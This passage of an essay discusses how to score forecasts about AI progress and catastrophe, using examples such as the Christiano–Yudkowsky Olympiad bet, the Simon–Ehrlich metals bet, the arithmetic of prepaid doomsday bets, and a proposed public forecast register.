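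Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Given that result, the experts' 60% forecast for 2040 would earn a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But 60% spread evenly over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in any one year, so the experts were probably very surprised to see a solution so soon. Asking them for probabilities at several dates would have shown how surprised they were.

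Making a question easier to score can also make it harder to understand, as happened with one of the panel's questions. Respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s*, criticizes the lack of a "none of these" option. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that the question asked how the panel would vote in 2030 on which scenario had come closest. Someone 60% sure of moderate progress might answer 60%, or might answer 95% because they expected nearly everyone to vote for it. The institute corrected its description of the question but said the main findings still stood. Titotal suggests asking directly about progress and keeping the scoreable question separate.

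In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, used some of the panel's questions to compare 18 months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but he still forecast that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones by December 2027.

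Todd reports his own worst misses, which makes his account more credible. But he mostly compares people's central estimates with the results, and doesn't calculate Brier or log scores. He also chose which forecasts to include, and a different selection gives a milder result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, and found the median almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and 20 percentage points too low on a hacking benchmark. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high.

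Both results can be right, because AI progress in 2026 was exceptional and affected nearly every question at once. As with the XPT's AI questions, the misses are roughly one large surprise, and people who expected fast progress get credit only for being right about speed. None of the questions Todd scored tests whether advanced AI will be dangerous, and he notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect so far on jobs and economic growth.

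### Two men and a Mathematical Olympiad

Bets should make people more careful about what they claim, since a bet on a vague prediction is hard to settle. They also require two people who disagree to find an outcome on which their predictions differ.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent part of 2021 looking for such a question. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fairly steady progress, and Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They settled on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and staked reputation instead of money. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

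In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result favored his view over Christiano's by only two to one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky's, and it would take five independent results like this to pass 20 to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored Christiano's view by only 1.1 to one. Christiano's 8% was also far better than the 2.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for superforecasters in the XPT, so he was still a good forecaster of AI despite losing the bet.

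The result is better evidence about how fast AI is progressing than about whether progress comes in sudden jumps. A DeepMind system had missed gold by one point in 2024, so progress on this contest looked fairly gradual, which fits Christiano's general view.

In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down how his views would change if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from about 30% to 50%. Stating such changes in advance is rarer than naming odds, and more useful, because readers can hold him to those numbers.

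### Five metals and one decade

The most famous bet about catastrophe was on the price of metals. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, and challenged him to bet on their prices. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, with a notional $200 of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less.

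All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The outcome was a fair test of the claim that population growth would soon make metals scarce, but not of the warning of famine that made Ehrlich famous, because metal prices can fall during a famine. They also change for reasons unrelated to how much metal is left. The price of tin fell by more than half, partly because an international agreement that had propped it up collapsed in 1985.

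The choice of decade also mattered, because prices in 1980 were high after a decade of shortages and inflation. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Those periods overlap, so a single boom can count for him many times, but Simon's victory is still much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Two people who want to settle a disagreement about a century should agree on several indicators and several start dates, and check beforehand how often each side would have won in the past.

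### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so the sceptic has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation.

To find the probability at which this is a fair deal, let A be the amount received, r the yearly interest rate after inflation, T the number of years and R the repayment. By the end, the money received is worth A(1 + r)^T. If p is the chance that the world ends, the expected repayment is (1 − p)R. Setting the two equal gives

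p = 1 − A(1 + r)^T / R

or one minus the amount received with interest, divided by the amount repaid. Yudkowsky gains on average if his own probability is higher than this, ignoring the chance that he doesn't pay.

| Yearly interest after inflation | $100 after 13 years | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | About zero |

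So we can't infer a single probability from the bet, even if both men cared only about money. Yudkowsky said, not entirely seriously, that he also hoped to use Caplan's unbroken record of winning bets to save the world.

The formula also assumes that Yudkowsky benefits from the $100 before the world ends, which he won't if he leaves it in the bank. And it compares the bet with having no loan at all. An ordinary bank can't collect after the end of the world either, so anyone who can borrow from one at less than 5.5% after inflation should prefer the bank loan, however likely they think the end is. A warner may therefore refuse such a bet only because they can borrow at a lower rate.

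Prepaid bets work even less well for small probabilities. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within 13 years at 3% and another at 0.38%. At 2% interest, the fair repayment on $100 is $133.36 for the first and $129.85 for the second. Their estimates differ eightfold, but the repayments differ by only about $3.50, roughly the effect of changing the interest rate by a fifth of a percentage point.

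### What a register entry should contain

Someone who issues a warning could avoid most of these problems by filling in a short form. In the invented example below, the author is worried about engineered pandemics.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and date | A pathogen that people made or modified kills at least 10 million people within 24 months, before 1 January 2041 |
| Probability | 3% |
| Resolution rule | World Health Organization estimate of deaths. If the origin is in dispute, the judges publish a probability by 2043, and graders score against that |
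| Conditional branches | 2% if the US, the EU and China all require DNA suppliers to screen orders by the end of 2030, and 4% if they don't. Each is equally likely |
| Early sign | In a 2029 audit, at least ten of 20 suppliers ship a disguised dangerous sequence |
| What it would change | 5.8% if they do, 1.0% if they don't |
| Judges | Two named people, one chosen by a critic, and a third to break ties |
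| Register | Public and permanent. New estimates appear beside old ones |

The forecasts for the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, must average to the overall forecast of 3%. The author thinks that ten or more suppliers would fail the audit in 80% of the futures that lead to the disaster and 40% of the others, which makes that result 41% likely. The chance of disaster is 5.8% after that result and 1.0% otherwise, and weighting these by 41% and 59% gives 3%. So a warner who says that a bad audit would alarm her but a good one would prove nothing has made a mistake, and a reader can point it out in 2027 without waiting for 2041. Conditional trees offer a way to find early signs worth including.

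*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade, and it lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

Choosing judges is difficult in a small field. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, points out that scientists won't want competitors to mark their predictions, although competitors may be the only people who understand them. In his proposed database, rivals negotiate the wording before anyone forecasts. Two teams of storm modellers might start with whose model will be "more accurate" and settle on whether Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024, which takes little expertise to judge. The entry should also name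 replacement judges, since one of the health agencies chosen to settle the Rees–Pinker bet had ceased to exist.

The register should show every overdue forecast as well as those with scores. The State of AI Report, an annual review, comes close to this by listing all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But it scores its own predictions, and its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities. That rate would be excellent if each prediction had a 20% chance of coming true, and poor if each had a 90% chance.

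### Objections to keeping score

**Information hazards.** A detailed forecast about engineered pandemics could help someone cause one. Its author could seal the forecast by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that anyone can later check against the original but can't use to reconstruct it. However, someone could cheat by sealing all 32 possible sets of answers to five yes-or-no questions and later opening only the correct one. The register should therefore number each person's sealed entries and have a judge open all of them on a fixed date, even if the public sees only the scores.

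Forecasters can improve their scores by asking about things they already know. Even honest forecasters may build their reputations in areas where forecasting is easy. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them mostly by forecasting technical progress, while their political forecasts mostly failed. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

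One answer is to report improvement over a baseline. Open Philanthropy's Brier score of 0.217 is 13% better than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. AI forecasters now offer a tougher baseline that is easy to obtain. The register could record an AI forecast on the day someone files an entry, and give credit only for beating it. This would work less well for conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the unsolved problems for AI forecasters. Forecasters can also choose questions of varying difficulty. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives an easier AI milestone an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance in each of five subjects.

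If a funder judges a biosecurity group by how many suppliers pass an audit, the group may teach suppliers to recognise the audit's test orders, which would raise the pass rate without reducing the danger. AI companies can likewise train models for a particular benchmark. Using several indicators helps, as does having an outsider choose the test orders and replacing an indicator once people start working towards it. These measures are not fully reliable, which is another reason to keep the long-range probability on the form, where a warner can say that an indicator no longer measures the danger well.

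**Penalties for candour.** Critics can find 23 misses in the State of AI Report's record, but they will find none for a pundit who never wrote anything down. This is probably the most serious objection, because searching for misses discourages the people whose records would be most useful, as punitive inspections did on offshore oil rigs.

Funders and journals could treat having no forecasting record as worse than having a mediocre one. At first, they should reward people for filing complete forecasts and scoring them on time, and wait for a few hundred results before comparing accuracy. They should also not give a single prize to the top scorer, since that encourages people to gamble on extreme forecasts. Lifland and colleagues disclosed that their model had given a probability of less than 4% to what METR found, which critics can easily quote against them. A funder should mark the forecast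 down but credit them for disclosing it.
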